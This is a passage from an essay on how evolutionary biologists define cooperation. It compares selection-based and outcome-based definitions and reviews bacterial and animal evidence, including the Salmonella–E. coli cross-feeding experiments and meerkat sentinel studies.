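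Their choice is harder to defend when helpers stop getting a return. Suppose that female evening bats nurse unrelated pups because the grown pups will later lead them to food, but then insects become so evenly spread that following another bat is useless. If nursing now lowers a female's fitness by 1 per cent, and 99 per cent of females have inherited the tendency, the share will take about 460 generations to fall to half. Throughout that time, females with the tendency still nurse unrelated pups, and the pups still benefit.

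If only present selection counts, the nursing stopped being cooperation as soon as the return disappeared, even though the bats behaved as before. If recent selection also counts, the nursing remains cooperation for a while, but the definition has to specify how recent the selection must be. A definition that requires all parties to gain excludes the nursing immediately, because the nurses now lose by it, while one that requires only a recipient to gain includes it for as long as it continues to benefit a recipient.

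Suppose that two populations of microbes release the same amount of waste under the same conditions, and that each cell gets the same return from its neighbours. The release began as waste disposal in one population and as an investment in neighbours in the other. A definition by origin would classify them differently, although no experiment on the living cells could tell them apart. A definition by present selection would treat them alike unless selection on them now differed, for example because neighbours in one population had stopped returning anything.

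"Maintained" also needs care when every individual behaves in the same way, because selection acts only on differences. If mutants that release less waste keep appearing and dying out, selection is maintaining the release. If no such mutant has appeared for a thousand generations, we can say only that selection would remove one if it appeared. West and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it should be enough that selection would remove such a mutant. Otherwise, whether a cell cooperates would depend on whether a mutation had recently occurred in some other cell.

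### The same dispute about functions

Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about what it means for a trait to have a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, even though doctors find the sound useful.

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. The heart's function is to pump, for example, because pumping explains why animals have hearts and thumping doesn't. Ruth Millikan developed a related account in the 1980s, in which a trait's function depends on what earlier versions of the trait did that caused them to be copied. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that only recent history should count, so that a trait doesn't keep a function that stopped mattering long ago. Philosophers call these selected-effect accounts.

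In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the system that contains it, whatever the part's history. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because pumping explains how the body circulates blood. Someone studying how nutrients move through a savannah could equally say that elephant dung has the function of feeding beetles.

The selected-for definition of cooperation resembles selected-effect accounts of function, and outcome definitions resemble Cummins's account. Some arguments apply equally well to both disputes. William Harvey worked out that the heart circulates blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so people can discover what a part does without knowing why selection favoured it. Outcome definitions of cooperation have the same practical advantage, because researchers can apply them without knowing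 why selection favoured a behaviour. The argument for considering only recent history also applies to cooperation, as the microbe's channel shows.

The complaint that Cummins allows too many functions also applies to definitions of cooperation that count any benefit to a recipient, since almost everything an animal does benefits something. It applies less to an all-parties definition, which always requires each party's fitness to rise, whereas Cummins lets the investigator choose which system and which ability to study.

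Another advantage of selected-effect accounts is that they explain how something can fail to perform its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because that is why animals have hearts. Cooperation is more complicated, because it seems to require that somebody benefits. Halperin and Levy, in *What, If Anything, is Biological Altruism?*, imagine worker ants whose nest is destroyed by a flood before it can help the queen. Biologists would still regard nest-building as a way of helping. But Birch points out in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *Kin Selection*, that a meerkat's alarm call isn't social behaviour if the meerkat is alone in a laboratory. The argument about failure therefore supports a selection-based definition of cooperative *behaviour*, but it doesn't show that cooperation takes place when nobody benefits.

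Many philosophers now accept both kinds of function, because one explains why a part exists and the other explains how a system works. Biologists could treat cooperation in the same way, as long as they say which kind they mean.

### Sorting social behaviour by its history

In *The Philosophy of Social Evolution* (2017), Birch applies the recent-history idea to Hamilton's four categories of social behaviour. He would sort behaviours by their recent selection history rather than by their current effects on fitness. He says this amounts to classifying them by function if one accepts a recent-history account of function. In a definition that Halperin and Levy quote, he calls a behaviour altruistic if selection has recently maintained it because it helps others reproduce, even though it reduces the actor's own reproduction.

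The bats show why this could be useful. Once the nurse no longer gets a return, nursing harms her and benefits the pup, so it counts as altruism if classified by its current effects. But selection favoured nursing only when it benefited the nurse over her lifetime, and the habit has outlasted those conditions. A biologist who looked for a hidden advantage in this "altruism" would not find one.

Birch's approach also has a drawback. If we treat mutual benefit like altruism, it covers only behaviour that selection has maintained partly because others gain. Joining a flock for one's own safety then has no obvious place in the table, although it counts as mutual benefit in Hamilton's original scheme. Biologists would still need a way to describe how this behaviour affects the other birds.

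Another problem with sorting acts by their effects is that those effects can depend on what others do. In the stag hunt described earlier, if a player's partner hunts stag, choosing stag over rabbits raises the player's payoff from 3 to 5 and the partner's from 0 to 5, which is mutual benefit. If the partner hunts rabbits, the same choice lowers the player's payoff from 2 to 0 and raises the partner's from 2 to 3, which is altruism.

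If a share *p* of the population hunts stag, hunting stag has an average effect of 4*p* − 2 on the player. It is therefore altruistic on average when fewer than half the population does it and mutually beneficial when more than half does. Chasing the crow in the by-product game benefits both sides whatever the neighbours do. When stag hunting is common, both behaviours count as mutual benefit, but only chasing the crow could spread from a few individuals. Biologists therefore need the full table of payoffs, not just a label for a behaviour's effects, to find out how it could get started.

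### Parasites and the question of who is acting

Halperin and Levy accept that definitions based only on effects have problems. Most newly hatched sea turtles die on the beach, where birds eat them. The birds reliably gain at the hatchlings' expense, but nobody thinks the hatchlings are being altruistic. Definitions that require selection to favour the behaviour because it benefits others exclude such cases.

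However, Halperin and Levy argue that this requirement includes cases of parasitism. Their example is a katydid, an insect that can't swim and normally avoids ponds. When a parasitic hairworm infects it, the katydid jumps into the water and drowns, and the worm emerges to breed. Selection has maintained this behaviour because it benefits the worm, despite the harm to the katydid. If jumping is the katydid's behaviour, it seems to be altruistic under Birch's definition. They add that katydids may lack a defence because evolving one would reduce their fitness overall.

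We can resolve this by adding to the definition that the relevant selection should act on inherited differences among the *actors*. Worms that make katydids jump leave more offspring than worms that don't, so the worm's gain explains a trait of worms. It doesn't explain why katydids jump, because the worm's success doesn't cause katydids that jump to leave more offspring. If a defence would reduce katydids' reproduction more than it helped, that is also true whether or not the worm breeds.

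Their other objection is harder to answer, because this solution assumes we know who the actor is. Sterile worker ants are a standard example of altruism, but in some species chemicals released by the queen or other workers suppress their reproduction. In other species, a larva's food determines whether it becomes fertile, or workers lay eggs and their nestmates eat them. In these cases, it is unclear whether a worker gives up reproduction or other ants prevent it from reproducing.

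Halperin and Levy write about altruism, but the same problem affects any definition of cooperation that begins with an actor. When a hungry vampire bat gets blood from a well-fed one, a researcher using West and colleagues' definition asks why selection favours giving the blood. The researcher must first decide whether the well-fed bat gave it or the hungry bat extracted it. An all-parties definition avoids this decision because it requires only that both bats gain from the interaction. This is an advantage, but it comes from leaving out the question that West and colleagues want to answer.

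### Would it help to use different words?

One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to stop using the disputed word and see what people still disagree about. When a bird joins a flock only for its own safety, both sides accept that the bird gains, that its neighbours gain, and that the neighbours' gain doesn't explain why it joined. They disagree only about whether to call this "cooperation".

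Bshary and Bergmüller propose a vocabulary that makes this easier. They use "helping" for behaviour that increases another individual's direct fitness, and "cooperation" for interactions in which members of the same species increase each other's direct fitness. They also distinguish immediate payoffs from lifetime effects. They call an act "investing" if it harms the actor now and benefits the recipient, even if a later return makes it beneficial to the actor over its lifetime.

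Like Lehmann and Keller, Bshary and Bergmüller separate direct benefits that don't depend on the recipient's response from those that do. This is close to the distinction West and colleagues care about, between a by-product and help that selection favours for its effect on an unrelated recipient, but Bshary and Bergmüller don't use it to decide what counts as cooperation.

Separate words are especially helpful when researchers know only some of the facts about a behaviour. Someone who finds that chicks survive better with a helper can report that the bird is helping, and leave open whether it gains and why selection favours its behaviour. But separate words don't remove every ambiguity. Bshary and Bergmüller use "cooperation" both for immediate mutual gain and for mutual gain over a lifetime, because they expect immediate gains to add up to lifetime ones. That won't always happen, as the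 earlier case of birds competing for seed shows.

West and colleagues argue for a single definition because people who use one word for different things may argue when they agree or fail to notice that they disagree. They also say that redefining terms usually adds to the confusion. Yet they open their paper with Alan Grafen's 1984 remark about a difference of approach, that there was "no disagreement about matters of substance".

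Like Hesse and O'Brien's warning about confusion, this is a good reason to share *a* definition, but not necessarily theirs. West and colleagues also acknowledge that classification isn't always useful. For example, researchers have successfully predicted how bacterial investment in shared products varies with conditions without deciding whether the investment is altruistic or mutually beneficial.

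Researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of cooperation. The title of Taborsky's 2007 paper refers to the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which people can't finish a tower because they no longer share a language. Six years later, Requejo-Martínez wrote that the debate seemed to have changed nothing. He then added another definition, in which one strategy is more cooperative than another if a recipient does better when it meets the first strategy than when it meets the second.

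In *Cooperation*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, Alexander uses another standard, by which an individual cooperates when it would have had higher fitness had it acted otherwise. He therefore questions whether by-product mutualism counts as cooperation. West and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without requiring that cooperators lose fitness.

Alexander's requirement that cooperation involve a sacrifice is hard to apply to his own example of reciprocity. He considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a two-thirds chance of another round after each one. Two tit-for-tat players earn 9 each on average, while a player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 7, so a tit-for-tat player that meets another loses nothing over the whole game by cooperating. Its behavior meets Alexander's definition only if we measure payoffs one round at a time. People who agree that cooperation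 requires a sacrifice can therefore still disagree about the period over which to measure it.

### What remains in dispute

Even if biologists could define cooperation however they liked, some definitions might be better than others. Birch argues in his thesis that a technical definition should roughly match what people ordinarily call cooperation, because otherwise experts and the public will misunderstand each other, and theorists may lose sight of what they set out to explain. He describes the ordinary idea of cooperation as living things appearing to work together or help one another towards common goals.

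Ordinary usage fits neither definition perfectly and favours neither overall. If every benefit to a recipient counts, the elephant cooperates with the dung beetles, which hardly anyone would say. But one of Birch's first examples of human cooperation is a group that hunts animals too large for one person to kill. The selected-for definition could exclude a similar hunt by animals, for the same reason it excludes the stag hunt.

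Biologists can also disagree about facts, such as whether a hornbill's extra warnings bring it more food, or whether a bacterium releases more of a nutrient because its neighbours benefit. These disagreements are about how selection acts in a particular species, so they can be resolved by evidence but not by choosing a definition.

The most important remaining disagreement is about which behaviours are worth grouping together, and the answer depends partly on what someone wants to predict. Suppose two species of bacteria feed on each other's waste. An ecologist predicting what will happen if one dies out needs to know only that each benefits from the other, because the survivor will grow more slowly whatever the reason for the exchange. An evolutionary biologist may want to predict whether one species would evolve to release less waste if that waste stopped feeding the other. Knowing that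 both benefit isn't enough to predict this, because it depends on whether feeding the other species helps to maintain the release.

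## Evidence from bacteria

Bacteria are well suited to testing why selection favours a trait. Researchers can compare strains that differ in a single gene, choose which cells live together, and maintain a population for thousands of generations. They can also remove the benefit a cell gets from helping a neighbour and see whether the help persists.

### Growing two strains apart and together

West and Griffin describe the standard test of whether a bacterial trait is cooperative, which compares two strains that are genetically identical except that only one secretes a product its neighbours can use. If the secretion is cooperative, producers should outgrow non-producers when each strain grows alone, because only producers have the product. When the strains grow together, non-producers should outgrow producers, because both can use the product but only producers spend resources making it.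 In West and Griffin's hypothetical example, the mixture as a whole also grows more slowly than producers alone.

Researchers have run this test on siderophores, on enzymes that digest proteins and on enzymes that destroy antibiotics. They began with liquid cultures, then moved on to films of bacteria on surfaces and to infections. According to West and Griffin, most of the later experiments confirmed that these products were cooperative. They add that the test is informative only where cells need the product, so testing siderophores where iron is plentiful would reveal little.

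Non-producers can also make an infection less dangerous. In rats infected with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that secretes siderophores and several other shared products, adding non-producers halved the death rate.

Something like the mixed culture occurs naturally in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that leaves the lungs open to long infections. Over time, *P. aeruginosa* in their lungs tends to stop making siderophores. Two facts suggest that cheats displaced the producers. Cells that stop making siderophores start taking iron from haem, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin, by a route that seems less efficient but benefits only the cell that uses it. West and Griffin therefore reject the explanation that the cells no longer needed to scavenge iron. Non-producers also keep the ability to absorb siderophores until every other strain has stopped making them.

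### Functions that leak

According to the Black Queen hypothesis, microbes lose burdensome functions when their neighbours already perform them and leak the benefits. This raises a problem for the standard test, because the neighbours may perform those functions only because they themselves benefit.

Hesse and O'Brien describe several ways this can happen. A cell may discharge waste or surplus nutrients, secrete an enzyme that works outside the cell, or destroy a poison internally, which leaves less of it for nearby cells. Some marine microbes break down hydrogen peroxide in this way, and *Prochlorococcus*, a bacterium that lacks the genes to do so, relies on them. Performing the function must be a burden for the cell that loses it, because otherwise losing it would bring no benefit, but it need not be a burden for the supplier, which may only be discharging waste.

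Dependence of this kind can evolve quickly. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, normally makes its own amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Hesse and O'Brien report that when populations of *E. coli* evolved in surroundings that contained amino acids, mutants appeared in fewer than 2,000 generations that could no longer make amino acids they needed. The mutants absorbed these amino acids from the surroundings or from neighbours that still made them. They had a significant advantage over their ancestor when the two competed in the presence of amino acids, so selection probably favoured the loss. Similar mutants also evolved in a medium without amino acids, though to a much lesser extent.

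The mutants benefit from their neighbours, so the broadest outcome definition counts this as cooperation. An all-parties definition doesn't, unless the neighbours also gain something from the mutants. The selected-for definition doesn't either, because the mutation changed the cells that receive amino acids, and the result provides no evidence that their gain made the neighbours leak more.

Another experiment that Hesse and O'Brien describe gives better evidence about why the supplier keeps supplying. Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues engineered one type of *E. coli* to live on mannose and another to live on galactose. Both carried a gene for an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic ampicillin outside the cell. They expected that, as the types evolved together, one would lose its resistance and depend on the other. In 15 of 18 populations the galactose feeders became susceptible to ampicillin,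 while the mannose feeders stayed resistant throughout.

The mannose feeders kept supplying the enzyme because they had less natural resistance to ampicillin and so gained more from the enzyme. If chance had decided which type remained the supplier, each type should have done so about half the time. Instead, a type's own need for the enzyme predicted whether it would go on protecting the other, as a by-product explanation implies. The selected-for definition would not count this protection as cooperation unless the galactose feeders' survival also benefited the mannose feeders.

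The enzyme would still look cooperative in something like the standard test. Resistant cells would outgrow susceptible ones in ampicillin if each type grew alone, but among the galactose feeders, susceptible cells replaced resistant ones once the mannose feeders were destroying the drug.

### How a private function can pass the test

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an enzyme breaks down a toxin, and that making it lowers a cell's fitness by 2 units. A producer gains 6 units from its own enzyme and up to 4 more from enzyme that leaks from other producers, in proportion to their share of the population. A non-producer gets only the leaked enzyme, which is worth more to it, up to 9 units in the same proportion, because it has no other protection.

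| Share of producers | Producer's gain | Non-producer's gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | – | 8 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.65 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

A mixture that began with 90 per cent producers would show all the results in West and Griffin's illustration. Producers do better than non-producers, by 8 to 0, when each grows alone. In the mixture, non-producers do better than producers, and the mixture as a whole does worse than producers alone.

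However, the non-producers' gain gives producers no advantage. Producers settle at 80 per cent of the population because, below that level, a cell does better by protecting itself than by relying on leaks. If leaked enzyme were useless to other cells, producers would gain 4 and non-producers nothing, and production would spread to every cell. The benefit to other cells therefore stops production from spreading beyond 80 per cent and does not help it reach that level.

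West and Griffin rightly say that a private benefit doesn't remove the problem of cheats, since non-producers still take over a fifth of this population. But their own definition of cooperation requires that selection favour a trait because it benefits others, and passing the standard test shows only that others can exploit the trait.

Testing several mixtures helps distinguish the possibilities. In the invented example, producers win if they start at 50 per cent. Brewer's yeast behaves similarly when it feeds on sucrose, which some cells break down outside themselves into simpler sugars. These cells capture only about 1 per cent of the sugar they release, but that is enough to give them an advantage when they are rare. In one experiment that began with 10 per cent producers, their share hardly changed in ten days.

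If non-producers eliminate producers whatever the starting mix, the private benefit of production isn't enough to maintain it under those conditions. The lung infections look more like this, because siderophore production can disappear completely even though the cells still need iron. Where production persists, something other than the producer's private benefit is probably helping to maintain it.

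### Changing who gets the benefit

A better test of the selected-for definition uses the same two strains but varies which cells receive the product. Researchers divide a mixture of producers and non-producers into many small populations. If each population starts from a single cell, its members are all clones, so producers share only with other producers. If each starts from many cells, or if the researchers keep mixing the populations, non-producers get much of the benefit.

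West and Griffin report that such experiments give very repeatable results, with producers eliminating non-producers when relatedness is high and the reverse when it is low. In one experiment, *P. aeruginosa* evolved inside mice. The cooperative strain used quorum sensing, in which cells release signal molecules and switch on certain genes when the signal builds up. At high relatedness it beat a strain without quorum sensing, but at low relatedness it lost.

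These results are much stronger evidence of cooperation in West and colleagues' sense than the standard test alone. Producers succeeded at high relatedness, which shows that the recipients' gain contributes to selection. They were eliminated at low relatedness, which shows that the private benefit wouldn't have been enough to sustain the trait. The trait therefore passes both the contribution test and the removal test. The leaky enzyme in the invented example would pass only the contribution test, because clonal groups would raise its producers from 80 per cent of the population to all of it, but mixing wouldn't eliminate them.

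Whether selection favours siderophore production depends on competition between strains as well as on relatedness. Kuemmerli (2010) let siderophore producers and non-producers of *P. aeruginosa* evolve in a well-mixed population, and in one treatment repressed competition between the two strains. Selection favoured producers in that treatment but not where the strains could compete. Repressing competition changed how much production reduced a cell's fitness without changing the relatedness of the cells that interacted. Whether producers lose to non-producers in a mixed culture therefore depends partly on how the strains compete there, so biologists can't treat that loss as a fixed property of siderophores.

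Laboratory populations may also differ from natural ones, so biologists look for traces of past selection in bacterial genes. Under Hamilton's rule, if a gene benefits only neighbours whose relatedness to the actor is 0.8, that benefit contributes four fifths as much to selection as an equal benefit to the actor. Selection should therefore remove harmful mutations less efficiently from genes for cooperative traits than from genes for private ones, leaving more variation within a species and more differences between species.

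West and Griffin report this pattern in *P. aeruginosa* and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, and average relatedness appears to be about 0.8. Biologists can use a program called SOCfinder to search bacterial genomes for genes that may underlie cooperative traits.

Genes that cells seldom use might also accumulate mutations, whoever benefits from their products. The studies partly address this by comparing genes that the same signalling system, quorum sensing, switches on. Among these, genes for shared products vary more than genes whose products stay inside the cell. This is good evidence that kin selection has acted on shared products in nature. It is weaker evidence about any one product, because the comparison is between groups of genes. The comparison also reveals little about help between species, which kinship can't explain.

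### From waste to costly exchange

Harcombe (2010), in *Novel cooperation experimentally evolved between species*, came closest to testing how a by-product exchange between species becomes cooperation in the selected-for sense. He paired *Salmonella enterica* with a strain of *E. coli* that couldn't make methionine, an amino acid it needs. The only food supplied was lactose, which *E. coli* can live on, and the *Salmonella* lived on the *E. coli*'s waste.

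A *Salmonella* cell that released methionine would grow more slowly, because making methionine uses resources. But the methionine would feed nearby *E. coli*, which would then discharge more waste. On a solid surface, cells stay close to where they began, so most of the extra waste would reach the methionine-releasing cell and its descendants. Under these conditions, *Salmonella* evolved to release methionine.

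Harcombe then removed each of the two conditions he thought necessary for the release of methionine. The release disappeared when *Salmonella* no longer consumed the waste. It also disappeared when he removed the spatial structure, because a benefit shared by every cell gives the releaser no advantage over its rivals.

If *Salmonella* had released methionine only for some private purpose, it should have kept doing so in the first control, when the waste no longer fed it. Methionine benefited *Salmonella* by making *E. coli* grow, so the recipient's gain was part of the reason for the release. This is almost exactly the change that West and colleagues had imagined in their two species of cross-feeding bacteria. Under their definition, *Salmonella* was now cooperating, while *E. coli* was still only getting rid of waste.

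*Parallel Mutations Result in a Wide Range of Cooperation and Community Consequences* (2016) later measured the trade-off in more detail. Researchers repeated the evolution experiment and obtained eight *Salmonella* strains that released enough methionine to support *E. coli*. Pairs that included the strains releasing the most methionine grew nearly twice as fast as pairs with strains releasing less, and *E. coli* made up a larger share of the faster-growing pairs. But the strains that released the most methionine also grew the slowest themselves. A mutant that released less could therefore outgrow them wherever it got the same benefit from *E. coli*.

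The genetics of these strains limits what the experiments show about nature. According to *Identification of the potentiating mutations and synergistic epistasis that enabled the evolution* (2017), *Salmonella* needed two mutations to release methionine reliably. One disabled or altered *metJ*, a gene that normally limits methionine production. The other changed *metA*, a gene for an enzyme that helps make methionine. Only the *metA* mutations arose while *Salmonella* was growing with *E. coli*. The researchers had obtained the *metJ* mutations beforehand by selecting for resistance to ethionine, a toxic mimic of methionine.

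The first of the two steps therefore had nothing to do with feeding a partner. This means we can't use the experiments to estimate how often bacteria that hadn't already taken that step would evolve to help another species, though it doesn't affect the conclusion about why selection favoured the second step. The experiments do suggest that a trait selected for one reason can make a later, cooperative trait possible.

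### When both partners give something up

In *Evolution of bidirectional costly mutualism from byproduct consumption*, Harcombe, Chacón and colleagues (2018) let the methionine-releasing *Salmonella* and their *E. coli* partners keep evolving together on agar plates. In several replicate communities, *E. coli* began to secrete galactose, one of the two sugars that make up lactose. The secretion harmed the *E. coli* cells that produced it and helped *Salmonella* grow.

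*E. coli* that secreted galactose gave away food they could have used. It would be hard to explain why this trait arose repeatedly unless they got something in return, probably extra methionine from better-fed *Salmonella*. *E. coli* that didn't secrete galactose grew more efficiently, but the two types coexisted.

Because both partners were now investing, the exchange came close to meeting Hesse and O'Brien's condition for a cooperative mutualism. Under an all-parties definition, the exchange was already cooperation when *Salmonella* was trading methionine for waste, since both species gained, and it remained cooperation after *E. coli* began to invest.

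Agar mattered in these experiments because it kept the benefits of helping close to the cells that helped, but cells can sometimes do this without agar. In *Reciprocal Fitness Feedbacks Promote the Evolution of Mutualistic Cooperation*, Preussger, Giri and colleagues (2020) found that bacteria could evolve to use extra resources to help each other in an environment without spatial structure. The bacteria formed clusters, where cells that helped their partners benefited from the partners' better growth. Non-cooperators had lower fitness than cooperators.

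Other species can also change how strongly selection favours help. Researchers added a third bacterium, *Methylobacterium extorquens*, to the partnership between *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. When it acted as an exploiter, taking carbon that *E. coli* released and giving nothing back, selection for methionine release became stronger, contrary to what the researchers had expected. When it instead supplied nitrogen to both partners, selection for methionine release was weaker than in the original pair. Measurements on two species may therefore not predict what happens in a larger community.

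But an increase in help isn't always evidence that selection favoured the help. In another experiment, two engineered strains of yeast exchanged lysine, an amino acid, for hypoxanthine, which cells use to make DNA. Mutations in a gene called *ecm21* repeatedly arose in the strain that consumed lysine. The mutations helped that strain grow when lysine was scarce and also made it release more hypoxanthine per unit of lysine it used. As a result, the partner and the whole community grew faster.

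The same mutations arose when the strain evolved alone with little lysine. It had no partner to benefit, so the mutations' advantage to the cell itself was enough to explain them, even though they might look like the evolution of generosity. The change counts as an increase in cooperation under an all-parties definition, but as an increase in a by-product under the selected-for definition. Evolving a strain without its partner is therefore a valuable control in any study of cross-feeding, and comparing producers with non-producers doesn't provide it.

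### Benefits whose causes are unknown

In *Disruption of methionine synthesis repressor makes Escherichia coli mutualistic to host stinkbug*, Wang, Koga and colleagues (2026) found that a very small genetic change, disrupting the gene that holds back methionine production, was enough to make *E. coli* living in the stinkbug *Plautia stali* beneficial to the insect. This is the same kind of change as the *metJ* mutations in *Salmonella*, which first spread because they protected cells from a poison.

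The stinkbug result shows how easily a mutualism could begin. The association counts as cooperation under an all-parties definition if the bacteria also gain from it. Under the selected-for definition, it counts only if the insect's gain helps the mutation to spread. That could happen if healthier insects carried more bacteria or passed more of them on, but only if bacteria with the mutation received more of this return than their rivals did. An experiment would have to compare how the mutation fared with and without this return.

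The choice of outcome definition also greatly affects how often bacteria count as cooperating. In *Positive interactions are common among culturable bacteria*, Kehe, Ortiz and colleagues (2021) measured 180,408 interactions among 20 soil bacteria supplied with 40 carbon sources. Positive effects between species were common, although biologists have often described them as rare. Most were parasitisms, in which one species grew better and the other grew worse. These bacteria therefore cooperate often if any benefit to a recipient counts as cooperation, but much less often if both species must benefit. Growth measurements can't show how many of the interactions are cooperation in West and colleagues' sense, because a cell that feeds its neighbour may be discharging waste, helping a neighbour that benefits it in return, or losing food to a competitor.

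## Evidence from animals

Researchers can change what a bird or mammal gains by helping and see how it responds, or record who helps whom over many years. They can't rerun the evolution of birds and mammals as they can with bacteria, because these animals live too long and have too few young.

### Blue jays in a feeding game

In 1995 Clements and Stephens had captive blue jays play repeated games for food. According to *The economic basis of cooperation* (Stevens and Stephens, 2004), the jays did not cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma but readily cooperated in a mutualistic game that offered no temptation to cheat.

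The jays cooperated when it brought them more food at once and defected when it didn't, as we would expect if they were following their immediate self-interest. Their failure to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't mean that they couldn't learn to. But in a by-product game, the choice that gets the actor the most food also benefits its partner, so we can't tell whether the partner's gain influences the choice.

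Stevens and Stephens built an apparatus to separate the two gains. Four pairs of jays lived in adjoining chambers with a transparent partition between them. A jay landed on one of two perches, and its choice sent food pellets to itself, its partner, or a bin that neither could reach. Each pair played each of the following games for 1,700 rounds, which took about 11 days. The last column shows how often both birds chose the cooperative perch in the final third of the rounds.

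| Game | Cooperative perch | Other perch | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect only | 2 pellets to partner | 2 pellets to self | 6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 pellets to partner | 2 pellets to self | 5% |
| Opponent control | 3 pellets to partner | 3 pellets wasted | 54% |

If the jays had chosen at random, both would have cooperated in 25 per cent of rounds.

In the first two games, a jay that cooperates gives up two pellets. The games differ only in the partner's gain, which is one pellet larger in the prisoner's dilemma. In theory this matters a great deal, because in that game two jays that always cooperate get 3 pellets each per round, while two that always defect get 2. The jays behaved almost identically in both games, so there is no sign that the partner's larger gain affected their choices, though four pairs is a small sample.

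Some of the jays' apparent generosity in the third game, where they could feed a partner without losing anything themselves, may be left over from training. Before each game, Stevens and Stephens trained the birds to use the cooperative perch until both did so in at least 75 per cent of rounds for three days running. The jays then had a reason to abandon the habit in the first two games but not in the third.

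During training, the cooperative perch gave three pellets to the bird that landed on it and nothing to its partner. Stevens and Stephens call this cooperation too, under the definition "joint action for mutual benefit". But neither bird's choice affected the other's food, so the training game wouldn't count as cooperation under either the selected-for definition or an all-parties one.

*Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) reported high and stable cooperation by jays when their partner was a trained bird that played tit-for-tat and their food accumulated over several rounds before they could eat it. The delay made the extra pellet from a single defection less tempting. A strong preference for immediate food may therefore be what usually prevents cooperation in these games.

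These experiments show what leads a jay to choose a perch, not why selection favoured that way of choosing. A parent bird may feed a chick simply because a gaping mouth triggers feeding, even though selection favoured this response because it keeps chicks alive. Evidence that an animal responds only to its own immediate reward therefore doesn't show that the benefit to others played no part in selection.

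### Meerkats on guard

Meerkats dig for prey in the Kalahari Desert and can't watch for predators while their heads are down. About half the time that a group is foraging, one member keeps watch from a raised position. In the teaching case *Guarding Behavior in Meerkats*, Short (2021) uses data from a 1999 study by Clutton-Brock and colleagues to ask whether these sentinels are making a sacrifice.

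Clutton-Brock and colleagues fed some meerkat helpers in six groups 25 grams of hard-boiled egg a day for 30 days, and compared them with unfed helpers in the same groups. They also compared ten meerkats' guarding on days when they had eaten egg with their guarding on five earlier days when they had not. Extra food made meerkats guard more and return to guard duty sooner.

Guarding also seemed to be safe. Sentinels stayed closer than foragers to a burrow they could escape into. Reed College's *Adaptive Value*, a student web page, puts the average distances, estimated from the study's graph, at just over 1.5 metres for sentinels and over 3 metres for foragers. In more than 2,000 hours of observation, no predator attacked a sentinel, probably because sentinels were usually the first to see predators. Solitary meerkats also spent time on guard, though they had no group to protect. Clutton-Brock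 and colleagues concluded that guarding may be a meerkat's best option once it has eaten enough, if no other animal is on guard.

The feeding experiment is good evidence that lost foraging time is a disadvantage of guarding, but it doesn't show who has to benefit for guarding to be worthwhile. Suppose lost foraging reduces a hungry meerkat's fitness by 6 units and a fed one's by 4. If guarding adds 5 units through the meerkat's own safety, it should guard only when fed. If guarding adds 3 units through its own safety and 2 because surviving companions are useful later, it should still guard only when fed, but now its companions' benefit is part of the reason.

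Guarding by lone meerkats is stronger evidence that the guard itself benefits. But it doesn't show that guarding is only selfish. A meerkat in a group might still guard for longer than its own safety requires because this benefits its companions, like the microbe that releases an eleventh unit of waste for a return.

Ostreiher and Heifetz (2017), in *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters*, compared the same birds alone and in groups. Arabian babblers are songbirds that live in groups, but the 38 they followed had left their groups or been chased out and were living alone in other groups' territories. All 38 still acted as sentinels, for an average of 8.4 minutes an hour, compared with 11.3 when they had belonged to a group. They gave about four series of alarm calls per hour of guarding in both situations. Ostreiher and Heifetz therefore suggest that the calls are mainly directed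 at predators and that warning companions may be a side benefit.

The difference of about three minutes an hour isn't a reliable measure of how much babblers guard for others. A lone bird on a treetop may reveal itself to the territory's owners, who would chase it away, and it may need more time to find food in an unfamiliar place. Both problems would reduce its guarding even if it had never guarded for others. But a lone bird also has no other bird to warn it of danger, which is a reason to guard more. It could therefore guard either more or less than it would for its own sake in a group.

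Sentinels in a group may also be watching for rivals. When dominant babblers became loners, their guarding fell from 15.9 minutes an hour to 8.6, while subordinates' guarding fell only from 9.5 to 8.4. The dominant birds may have been looking out for competitors that threatened their breeding position. *Sexually selected sentinels* likewise proposes that guarding helps males defend their paternity and dominance against challengers from outside the group.

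A later study, Santema and Clutton-Brock's *Meerkat helpers increase sentinel behaviour and bipedal vigilance* (2013), looked at whether meerkats guard more when others need more protection. Helpers of both sexes were more likely to act as sentinels after pups began joining the group on foraging trips. Female helpers also stood on their hind legs to look around more often and found less food. Santema and Clutton-Brock concluded that these behaviours are forms of cooperation. In the University of Cambridge's *Research suggests meerkat predator-scanning behaviour is altruistic*, Santema describes the question as whether protecting others is a side effect of guarding or one of the reasons for it.

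This is better evidence of selection for others' benefit than the feeding experiment, because it concerns a change in who needed protection. It would be stronger if we knew that pups didn't also make foraging more dangerous for the helpers. Noisy or slow pups might attract predators, for example, which would give helpers a selfish reason to watch more carefully.

A meerkat could watch for its own safety in silence, so the calls that sentinels make on watch may be more revealing than the watching. Rauber and Manser (2017), in *Discrete call types referring to predation risk*, played recordings of the most common of these calls to meerkat groups, which then foraged more and watched less. This shows that the calls benefit those who hear them. The next question is whether solitary meerkats also make them.

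### When danger makes helping worthwhile

The existence of sentinels alone does not show whether a group is selfish or cooperative. Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026), in *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, modelled groups in which everyone benefits equally from the group's total watching, but each animal bears the burden of its own. If reaching a lookout point is a large burden but watching from it is a small one, one or a few animals do all the watching. If each extra bit of watching is a greater burden than the last, as it may be in an open field, everyone watches a little. Both results held whether the animals maximised their own fitness or the group's average.

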